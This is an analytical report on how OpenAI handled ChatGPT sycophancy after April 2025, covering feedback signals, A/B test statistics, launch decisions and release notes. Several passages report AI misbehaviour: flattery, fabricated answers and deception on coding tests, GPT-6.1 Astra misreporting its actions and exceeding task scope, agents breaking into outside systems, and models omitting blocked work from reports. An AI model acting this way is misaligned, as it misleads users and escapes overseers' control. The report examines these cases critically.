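The router only chooses which model answers, so this training can change that choice but cannot make either model more flattering. If people asking about business plans tended to prefer the fast model's answers, the router could learn to send their questions to that model even when the reasoning model would give a more candid answer. The two models' sycophancy scores were close, so this probably did little harm in August 2025. Correctness is also one of the training signals, which gives some protection,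 at least for questions that have a correct answer.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Considering such feedback is different from rewarding a model for every thumbs-up, and a warm answer can still be honest. But people who miss GPT-4o's warmth may partly miss being agreed with, and may not distinguish the two in their feedback.

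A memo from December 2025 is stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to rely more on users' approval. On Monday 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. He called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey. They explain that these signals include users' one-click feedback, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of the answers, and describe the memo as an instruction to use more of it. They also report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. The benefit was engagement, and one person who had worked on the model told the reporters that the gain in daily active users was "a 'wow' bump".

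The memo is well sourced. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites its own sources for the "code red" and for Altman's call for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Only the Journal independently reported the words about user signals. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* repeats them but credits the Journal, so it is not a second confirmation.

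Altman's meaning is less certain. "Better use" could mean giving ratings more weight, but it could also mean discarding ratings that reward flattery, or checking whether users had to ask the same question again. Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, which makes the Journal's reading more likely. LM Arena scores models by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt. A model can rise in such a ranking by being more accurate or more pleasing, and the votes alone do not show which.

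In the memo, seven months after the apology, OpenAI's chief executive asked for greater use of the kind of data that had contributed to the problem. The memo does not prove that OpenAI trained any later model on more thumbs-up data than the April one, and outsiders cannot see how the company uses the ratings it collects through ChatGPT's buttons.

OpenAI also measured user preference when testing "safety summaries", which it developed to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. It reported "no meaningful user preference" in everyday chats between answers with and without the summaries. Measuring preference is a sensible way to check that a safeguard does not spoil ordinary conversations, but it would be a poor way to judge the safeguard in a conversation where the user likes the safer answer less.

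### What OpenAI added to its A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two groups that use different models. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 were weak because they compared only users' reactions, and the company later admitted that its tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

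By August, OpenAI was also judging the answers themselves, starting with an estimate of how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was in real conversations. In November, it reported similar measurements of GPT-5.1 for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. This method improves on its April testing because an answer can count against a model even if the user liked it.

In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI does not say who or what judged the answers. Automated graders probably judged most of them, since people could hardly read enough messages to find such rare problems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says that its system for flagging conversations has to tolerate some false alarms. The graders also have no perfect standard to learn from, because the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge answers about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with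 one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

The GPT-5.1 card compares each new model with its predecessor in the A/B tests:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

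Only one of the six results has high statistical confidence, and it conflicts with the offline test, in which GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. OpenAI explains that the offline conversations are close to a worst case, while the A/B test covers what users actually write. Both results can therefore be right, since a model could improve in ordinary conversations and still get worse in the most difficult ones.

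### How many users a test needs

OpenAI put the "wide error bars" on these results down to the rarity of bad answers and the relatively small size of its A/B tests. An illustration shows how large a test would have to be. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose that a new model would raise this to 0.18 per cent, a relative increase of 20 per cent. OpenAI wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase in a week-long test, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the models are equally good. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, a standard formula for the number of users in each group is:

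n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0015 and p₂ = 0.0018, n is about 287,000. A common rule of thumb, 16 × p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)², gives about 266,000. Either way, OpenAI would need more than 250,000 people on each model.

With 287,000 users in each group, about 431 would show signs of attachment with the old model and 517 with the new one, a gap of 86. Luck alone typically moves that gap by about 31 in either direction, so OpenAI needs a gap of at least 60 to rule out luck at the 5 per cent level. If the true difference is 86, the test would show a gap of 60 or more about four times in five. With only 20,000 users in each group, the expected numbers are 30 and 36, luck typically moves the gap by 8, and the test would detect the increase about one time in nine.

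The same formula gives very different results for other cases. The rate for psychosis or mania is OpenAI's estimate, while the 5 per cent and 0.015 per cent rates are invented.

| Share affected with the old model | Relative increase | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 8,200 |
| 0.15% (emotional attachment) | 100% | 16,000 |
| 0.15% (emotional attachment) | 50% | 52,000 |
| 0.15% (emotional attachment) | 20% | 287,000 |
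| 0.07% (psychosis or mania) | 20% | 616,000 |
| 0.015% | 20% | 2.9 million |

The bottom row of the table may be closest to what OpenAI is trying to measure. Its prevalence figures are for users who show signs of a problem, but its A/B tests count bad answers, and many of those users presumably get good ones. If one attached user in ten received a bad answer, a test would have to detect a rate of 0.015 per cent. Everyday sycophancy probably belongs near the top of the table, where a small test is enough.

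False alarms further increase the number of users a test needs. If 1,500 of a million users are really attached to ChatGPT, a system that flags 80 per cent of them and 0.2 per cent of everybody else would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 2,000 wrongly. A 20 per cent rise in the number of attached users would then increase the flags by only 7.5 per cent, from about 3,200 to 3,440. OpenAI would need about 900,000 users in each group to detect that increase.

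OpenAI has enough users for such tests. Platformer put the number at more than 800 million a week in October 2025, so 287,000 would be less than 0.04 per cent of them. The group on the new model could be as small as about 157,000 if OpenAI compared it with many millions of people on the old one. Small tests do expose fewer people to a model that may be harmful. But in the example, a test with 287,000 people on the new model would produce 86 extra cases of attachment, compared with 240,000 if OpenAI released the model to 800 million people without detecting the problem.

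A larger test would not reveal effects that take months to appear. To detect them, OpenAI could keep a small random group of users on the old model for half a year, then compare how they were doing with how users on the new model were doing. Such a trial would also provide evidence of long-term satisfaction, which ratings cannot provide.

### When OpenAI sees no increase

OpenAI has since reported less about its A/B tests. In its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI wrote that it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments. It had used the same words about self-harm in March for GPT-5.3 Instant, whose offline self-harm scores had fallen. Neither card includes rates, error bars or numbers of users.

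Nobody can tell how reassuring this is without knowing how many people took part in the test. If several million did, a harmful change would probably have shown up. If 20,000 did, a test of a model that raised emotional attachment by 20 per cent would show no statistically significant result about eight times out of nine. OpenAI said in both cards that it would investigate why its offline and online results differed. They may have differed because the online tests were too small to detect what the offline tests had found. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how large an increase each test could rule out.

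OpenAI continues to measure after launch, when it has far more conversations to sample, so the public release is the first test large enough to measure the rarest harms clearly. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.1 card that these post-launch results help it decide whether to take further steps, such as sending some conversations to a safer model.

### The missing volunteers

A rating alone shows only that someone liked an answer. Volunteers in an opt-in alpha could also explain their ratings to OpenAI, for example by reporting that the model called a terrible plan brilliant. Users posted such reports on social media as soon as the April update came out, and a few hundred volunteers might have made them earlier. If the model had flattered people in 5% of conversations, 200 volunteers with ten conversations each would have seen about 100 examples.

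Volunteers would be much less useful for detecting rare harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 per cent, a group of 1,000 would include one or two people with signs of emotional attachment on average, with a 22 per cent chance of including none. People who sign up to test software are also likely to be enthusiasts, and someone becoming dependent on ChatGPT may not see anything to complain about.

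A web search found no such alpha, but it did not check OpenAI's help pages, release notes and user forum separately, so it could have missed a small or short trial. Still, an alpha open to ordinary users needs a public invitation, so this promise is easier to check than the other two. At least one user asked to be considered as a tester of new tools and features, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Early ChatGPT user using AI in real small businesses*.

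OpenAI had already run alpha tests with users. TestingCatalog's *Here is what to expect from the limited alpha* describes a 2024 trial of ChatGPT's voice mode with a small group of users. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* describes a "Join alpha" banner that let people try ChatGPT's interface in other languages. Both trials tested product features, but a similar banner could invite users to try a new model.

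For its recent models, OpenAI has instead given early access to selected groups. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 "early-access partners". The timing matches the promise, but OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for complex work such as writing code and creating spreadsheets, and someone testing it on a spreadsheet has little chance to notice how it treats a lonely user.

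OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days". That left little time to act on complaints about the model's personality. OpenAI says its own staff had used Astra for weeks before the launch. Staff can notice a bad tone, as some did in April 2025, but the alpha test was supposed to include people from outside the company.

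OpenAI had announced two schemes for volunteers before the April rollback, so neither was a response to it. In *Early access for safety testing*, it invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next frontier models alongside its red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In *Open model feedback*, it asked developers, researchers and the broader community for ideas about a planned open model. TechRepublic's *Developers Wanted* reported that developers could also try early prototypes of that model at events.

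| Scheme | Who takes part | Open to ordinary users who volunteer? | Do they try the model before its release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised alpha | Users who want to give direct feedback | Yes | Yes |
| A/B test | A small share of users, chosen by OpenAI | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 early access | Nearly 200 partners | OpenAI mentions no open call | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, first stage | Selected organisations | No | Only shortly before other customers |
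| Safety testing | Researchers who apply | No | Yes |
| Open-model form | Anyone who fills it in | Yes | No, they only send ideas |

Public comment on the Model Spec would not be a substitute either, because commenters judge a written rule rather than a model's answers. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the April update.

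## Deciding whether a behaviour problem stops a release

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to stop a launch over a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good. The only publicly known time it did so was in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond its instructions and was not always honest about what it had done. Before that, OpenAI released three fast ChatGPT models in a row that each scored worse than its predecessor on at least one test of how models treat vulnerable users. It published those scores and usually explained why it went ahead, but the system cards do not specify how bad a result must be to block a launch.

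### Who approves a model's behaviour

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI promised that a model's behaviour would be explicitly approved before every launch, but it did not say who would approve it and has published little about this since. In an October 2025 overview of how it keeps users safe, OpenAI (2025) lists three bodies only by their initials, SAG, SSC and DSB. The first two are most likely its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews severe risks, and its board's Safety and Security Committee. DSB is probably the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft. It is unclear whether any of them reviews a model's personality.

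In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving Model Behavior, the team that objected to the April update, into the larger post-training group. The move could help, because people who dislike a model's tone can now influence its training from the start. It could also make their objections easier to overrule, since they now work for the group whose model they are judging.

OpenAI does have some kind of pass mark. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941 on a test that combines text and images about self-harm. Staff read through its failures and found that the automated grader had marked some acceptable answers as bad. They concluded that the model "meets safety launch requirements", according to the GPT-5.2 card, but OpenAI doesn't state those requirements there. Checking a grader by hand is good practice, and it shows that people at OpenAI can overrule a score. They did so here in favour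 of a launch, but OpenAI had promised that human judgement could also prevent one.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

The table compares three releases with the models they replaced. The last column shows each score as the share of answers that broke OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the shares are much higher than in ordinary use.

| New model | Test | Old score | New score | Bad answers |
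|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | 18.8% to 21.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | 53.4% to 31.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.938 | 5.5% to 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 11.7% to 0.5% |
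| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.955 | 21.5% to 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Mental health | 0.684 | 0.915 | 31.6% to 8.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, fixed conversations | 0.923 | 0.895 | 7.7% to 10.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, simulated users | 0.920 | 0.911 | 8.0% to 8.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 0.952 | 0.992 | 4.8% to 0.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Mental health, simulated users | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0% to 1.5% |

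In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI described the drops in the Instant model's mental health and emotional reliance scores as slight. The scores did fall only slightly, but the share of bad answers doubled on mental health and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance.

OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5's fast model. That is a weak comparison, because OpenAI had already replaced the August version in October to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. By November, the model that ChatGPT users had and would lose was the October version. GPT-5.1 Instant did keep most of the October version's improvement. The October version had gained 0.298 on emotional reliance and 0.693 on mental health, and GPT-5.1 Instant lost about 14 per cent of the first gain and 9 per cent of the second.

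The A/B test also showed the Instant model doing worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. Either result alone might have been due to chance, but two separate measurements had now pointed in the same direction. OpenAI released the model anyway, said it was investigating, and committed to improving the behaviour.

The decision on GPT-5.1 Thinking was much easier because the model had clearly improved on emotional reliance in the A/B test and its mental health score had risen by more than 0.2.

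Scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, so an outsider checking for a regression should compare the new model with the one users had the day before the release, using scores from the same card.

GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December 2025 and reversed most of the decline in scores. The Thinking model's emotional reliance score rose from 0.785 to 0.955 and its mental health score from 0.684 to 0.915. The Instant model's mental health score also rose, to 0.995. OpenAI wrote that the new models "especially improve" on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, but the Instant model's emotional reliance score fell again, from 0.945 to 0.938. This second fall is small enough to be chance, but after two releases the score was still below October's 0.986.

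GPT-5.2 Instant also did worse on a test that uses known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Its score fell from 0.976 to 0.878. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and said it would look into the rest for future updates.

### Deception in GPT-5.2

In May 2025, OpenAI named deception as one of the problems that could block a launch. GPT-5.2 Thinking's very mixed results on deception gave the company a reason to consider blocking that model's release.

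In one test, OpenAI asked models about images it had removed, so the honest response was to say that the image was missing. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 Thinking made up an answer 34.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 88.8 per cent of the time. With looser instructions, the rate still rose between the two models, from 34.1 to 54 per cent. On coding tasks that OpenAI had made impossible, measured deception rose from 17.6 to 25.6 per cent.

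OpenAI said that the strict format left GPT-5.2 Thinking no room to say the image was missing, and that the model put following instructions first. It also said that in some of the coding tasks, the instructions did not match the code the model had received, and the model tried to write the entire missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign" because the model was making an honest attempt at the job.

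In ordinary use, however, deception fell from 7.7 per cent with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6 per cent with GPT-5.2 Thinking, measured in conversations from A/B tests before the release. OpenAI was probably right to release the model, because honesty in ordinary conversations affects almost everyone, while very few people ask about an image that isn't there. But the decision shows that a large rise in deception on one of OpenAI's own tests does not automatically block a launch.

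### GPT-5.3 Instant and the April decision

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026. It scored worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant, both on fixed conversations and with simulated users. Its score for disallowed sexual content also fell, from 0.926 to 0.866. OpenAI said in the system card that declines for graphic violence and violent wrongdoing had low statistical significance. It added no such caveat for self-harm, which suggests that it took that decline seriously.

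For sexual content, OpenAI relied on safeguards in ChatGPT that work separately from the model. For self-harm, it relied on the A/B test, which had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and promised to keep monitoring after launch.

This argument was better than the one OpenAI used in April 2025, because the A/B test now checked for harmful answers as well as signs that users liked the model.

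Even so, the launch closely resembled the situation OpenAI had described when it promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements". The score on a set of difficult test conversations, which is a proxy measurement, had got worse, but the A/B test looked good and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

OpenAI could reply that it never promised to block a model for every decline, and no company could release anything under such a rule. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores also improved from 0.952 to 0.992 for emotional reliance and from 0.832 to 0.921 for refusing to help with non-violent crime. OpenAI may reasonably have thought these gains outweighed declines of 0.028 in one self-harm test and 0.009 in the other. But the card doesn't include this comparison. OpenAI instead relies on the A/B test, which is weak evidence about rare harms.

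The same card also reports a medical result that deserved more attention than it got. OpenAI grades its models' medical answers against criteria that doctors agree on. On the criteria for handling emergencies, GPT-5.3 Instant did 10.1 per cent worse than its predecessor, especially in judging when to ask for more information before sending someone to get help. OpenAI listed this among the model's "main weaknesses" but did not say whether it had counted against the launch.

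### How a blocking rule could work

A company that wants to block models for getting worse has to decide how sure it must be that they have got worse. The self-harm scores for GPT-5.3 Instant show how much depends on this. OpenAI does not give the number of test conversations, so suppose that it used 1,000 for each model. GPT-5.2 Instant would have passed 923 and GPT-5.3 Instant 895, a fall of 2.8 percentage points. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is:

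1.96 × √(0.923 × 0.077 ÷ 1,000 + 0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 1,000) = 0.025

The true fall would then be between about 0.3 and 5.3 points. With only 300 conversations for each model, the margin of error grows to 4.6 points, and the true change could be anywhere from an improvement of 1.8 points to a fall of 7.4.

Under a lenient rule, OpenAI would block a model only if the test proved it was worse. The model would fail a test of 1,000 conversations but pass a test of 300 with identical scores. This is perverse because a company could get more models through by testing them less.

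Under a strict rule, OpenAI would release a model only if the test ruled out a fall of more than, say, 2 points. GPT-5.3 Instant would fail with either number of conversations. To pass, OpenAI would have to improve the model, or run a larger test and show that the real fall was small. Medical researchers use this method, called a non-inferiority trial, to check that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one. They choose the acceptable margin before they see the results, so nobody can adjust it to suit the drug.

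OpenAI's statement that it "did not observe an increase" in harmful answers would satisfy the lenient rule, but would satisfy the strict one only if the A/B test had been large enough to detect an increase that mattered.

Which version OpenAI tests can matter as much as the rule for stopping a release. ChatGPT's newer models can vary how long they reason, and a model that behaves well when it thinks at length might behave badly when it answers at once. For its August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI ran all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most usage is at those settings. This makes the scores more relevant to typical users, who might otherwise get a less careful model than the one OpenAI tested.

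Published scores can also turn out to be wrong. On 22 September, 19 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's medical scores because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly (OpenAI, 2026, change log). It also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want it to do. OpenAI deserves credit for the corrections, but the first readers of the model's card had judged the launch by faulty figures.

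### A stricter standard for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI already nearly follows the strict rule for what a model might help people do, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for such abilities and requires safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI applied the safeguards to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 because it thought its models were on the verge of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could.

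OpenAI has also delayed releases over such risks. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, to allow more testing of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, explaining the caution: "This one can't be deprecated." Once people have downloaded a model, OpenAI cannot withdraw it the way it can withdraw one from ChatGPT.

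In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work less than two weeks later. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the critical level. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by then.

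OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty differently in the two kinds of case. It held Astra back because it could not rule out a danger, but released GPT-5.3 Instant because it had not seen an increase in harm. Some of this difference is reasonable. A model that can break into well-protected systems could do enormous damage in a day, while OpenAI can replace a chat model that handles self-harm badly, as it replaced the April update. But replacing the model does not help anyone who has already acted on its answer.

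### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Journal's report, says that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it had got worse in two areas and was not reliable enough to release. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.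 It was also worse at staying within the task the user had approved, which OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Both findings came from formal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor.

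According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this strength against unauthorised behaviour. A user who asks an agent to book a trip wants it to keep trying when the first website is down, but not to log in to a colleague's account. Training that rewards a model only for finishing the job could encourage both kinds of persistence.

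The decision fits the May 2025 promise well. Deception and reliability were both on OpenAI's list of possible reasons to block a launch. As in April 2025, OpenAI had a model that looked better than the previous one in many ways and staff who thought something was wrong with its behaviour, but this time it listened to them.

OpenAI also cancelled the release despite the harm to its business. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected stock market flotation. Jackson predicted that people would call the cancellation a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful, but he doubted that it was one because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

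### Why OpenAI stopped this model

Apart from its promises about ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful with this agent, which it knew to be worse at staying within its instructions. In July, its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, according to MacRumors (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. It then paused the training of its most advanced models, less than two weeks before the cancellation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the cancellation, while technology companies faced growing pressure to answer for how people could misuse their models.

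OpenAI also had a much stronger business case for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have for stopping a flattering chatbot. Companies that let an agent work on their files want to know what it did, and they will stop paying for one that misleads them. With this kind of fault, OpenAI's commercial interest roughly aligns with its customers' safety. But people enjoy flattery and return to a chatbot that gives it, as the A/B test of the April update showed, so blocking a sycophantic model would mean giving up usage that OpenAI could already see in its figures.

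The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop the release of an agent that behaves badly, but only modest evidence that it would stop the release of a sycophantic model. A closer test would be a warm, popular chat model that does well in its A/B test while several experienced testers complain that it agrees with everything. No such case has become public since April 2025.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back, but his main objection is that a company with money at stake should not judge whether its own model is safe enough. He wants governments to be able to assess models and make that decision. OpenAI's record strengthens his case, because it had failed several times to keep its models under control during testing and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. However, government approval would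 not necessarily help with sycophancy, because an official looking for hacking skills might approve a model that flatters lonely people.

Users also still had comparable agents after the cancellation, because GPT-6 Astra remained available. Jackson notes that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The next day, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI was still willing to expand the use of its existing agents after declining to make them worse by its own measures.

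Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would focus on making future models safer, while NPR reported that the release was delayed. Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra but, Jackson reports, planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It would keep the most expensive part of its work and redo some of the training.

### What OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2

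OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, in November 2026. It said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on the problem of scope. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

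Suppose a user asks for a summary of the complaints in five reports, and one of the files won't open. If the model summarises the other four without mentioning the fifth, the user will think the summary covers all five, even though the model invented nothing. This is close to one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, which it said substantially reduced the omissions. Instructions are quick to add, but OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that they change a model's behaviour less than post-training does. They also apply only in the products OpenAI adds them to. On 23 November, MacRumors reported, OpenAI began giving paying customers a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for ChatGPT's Chat tab. Instructions written for Codex would not help people using that version.

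The two decisions may be consistent. Failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than giving a false account of one's actions, and GPT-6.2 had improved on scope, where GPT-6.1 had got worse. The rise in omissions may also have been small. To find out how serious a problem had to be for OpenAI to stop a release, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI considered acceptable.

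### Testers' impressions

OpenAI promised to block launches based on "qualitative signals" as well as measurements, but the commitment to act on qualitative signals has the least evidence behind it. There is no public case of OpenAI stopping a release because testers disliked a model that had passed its tests. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, but the researchers who raised concerns about it had poor test results to support them. OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025 because of automated monitoring, after the model had reached users.

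Any company would find it hard to stop a launch on impressions alone. Testers disagree, some of them dislike every change, and a manager who cancels a model because four people found it "slightly off" will have trouble justifying that to the hundreds who built it. Test results are easier to defend, so the sensible response to a vague complaint is usually to turn it into a test, by collecting the answers that bothered people and checking whether the new model gives similar ones more often than the old model did. That might take a few days, so a tester's objection would need to be enough to delay a launch that long, even if it could not cancel one.

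OpenAI has not said that its testers can stop a release over a behaviour problem. Since GPT-5, though, a tester who thinks a new model is too agreeable could at least ask for its sycophancy score.

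## Telling users what has changed

Users depend on OpenAI's release notes to find out what has changed in a model. In May 2025 the company promised to announce every change to ChatGPT's models, however subtle, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. By the end of October 2026 it had posted notes on 16 changes to the default model. It described how the model's behaviour had changed in 14 of them, but it never named a known fault in the new version. It announced some changes to other models weeks late, or only when it undid them.

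### Why the April 2025 note fell short

OpenAI did publish a note on the update it later withdrew, telling users that GPT-4o was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Nothing in the note alerted users to possible flattery. OpenAI left out the new training signal based on users' ratings and the fact that some of its testers had found the model slightly off.

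A longer note might not have helped. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs about its late-March update, covering coding, formatting and some "fuzzy" improvements, but did not warn users about sycophancy there either. Altman later counted that update among the versions that were too sycophantic.

Changes in personality are hard to describe. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that people tended to prefer the new version, and that how to measure and communicate such changes was "an ongoing area of research". This difficulty is a fair excuse for being vague about tone, but a poor one for leaving out something testers have already noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI could have said in one sentence that some testers disliked the new tone, and users would have known what to look for.

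### Sixteen changes to the default model

OpenAI publicly logs changes in its *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover the whole product, and its *Model Release Notes*, which concentrate on models. The table combines entries from both logs, dated May 2025 to October 2026, in which OpenAI replaced or changed the default model for ordinary text chats. It leaves out voice, coding tools and the smaller models that people get after reaching a usage limit.

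| Date | Change | What OpenAI told users about the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | New system instructions for GPT-4o | Uses the image tool when someone wants an image |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Nothing specific |
| 15 August 2025 | Warmer GPT-5 | Adds small acknowledgements such as "Good question" |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant update | Recognises distress better and points to crisis services |
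| 22 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant for signed-out users | Nothing specific |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | More conversational, with less jargon |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Clearer structure, same warm tone |
| 22 January 2026 | New personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, adapts its tone to the context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | More measured, with key information first |
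| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant update | Fewer teasing offers to say more |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter answers, fewer emojis, more use of past chats |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Easier to read, fewer bullet points |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Handles complex requests better, adapts when users push back |
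| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go | More focused answers from Sol, nothing about Luna |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Mixes text with visuals and interactive tools |

The sample ends before OpenAI launched a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversations, which Europa Press covered on 24 November in *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026).

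Counting the limitations requires some judgement. In August 2025 OpenAI called warmth without sycophancy "an ongoing research challenge", which is a general difficulty rather than a known fault in that update. In May 2026 it warned that its writing tool, canvas, would no longer work with GPT-5.5 Instant, but that was a removed feature. A generous reader could count both, making two out of 16.

In June 2025, within six weeks of making the promise, OpenAI listed limitations for a new voice mode, a new reasoning model and an update to search. It warned, for example, that the voice mode sometimes produced sounds resembling advertisements or background music. OpenAI could have been just as frank about the default model.

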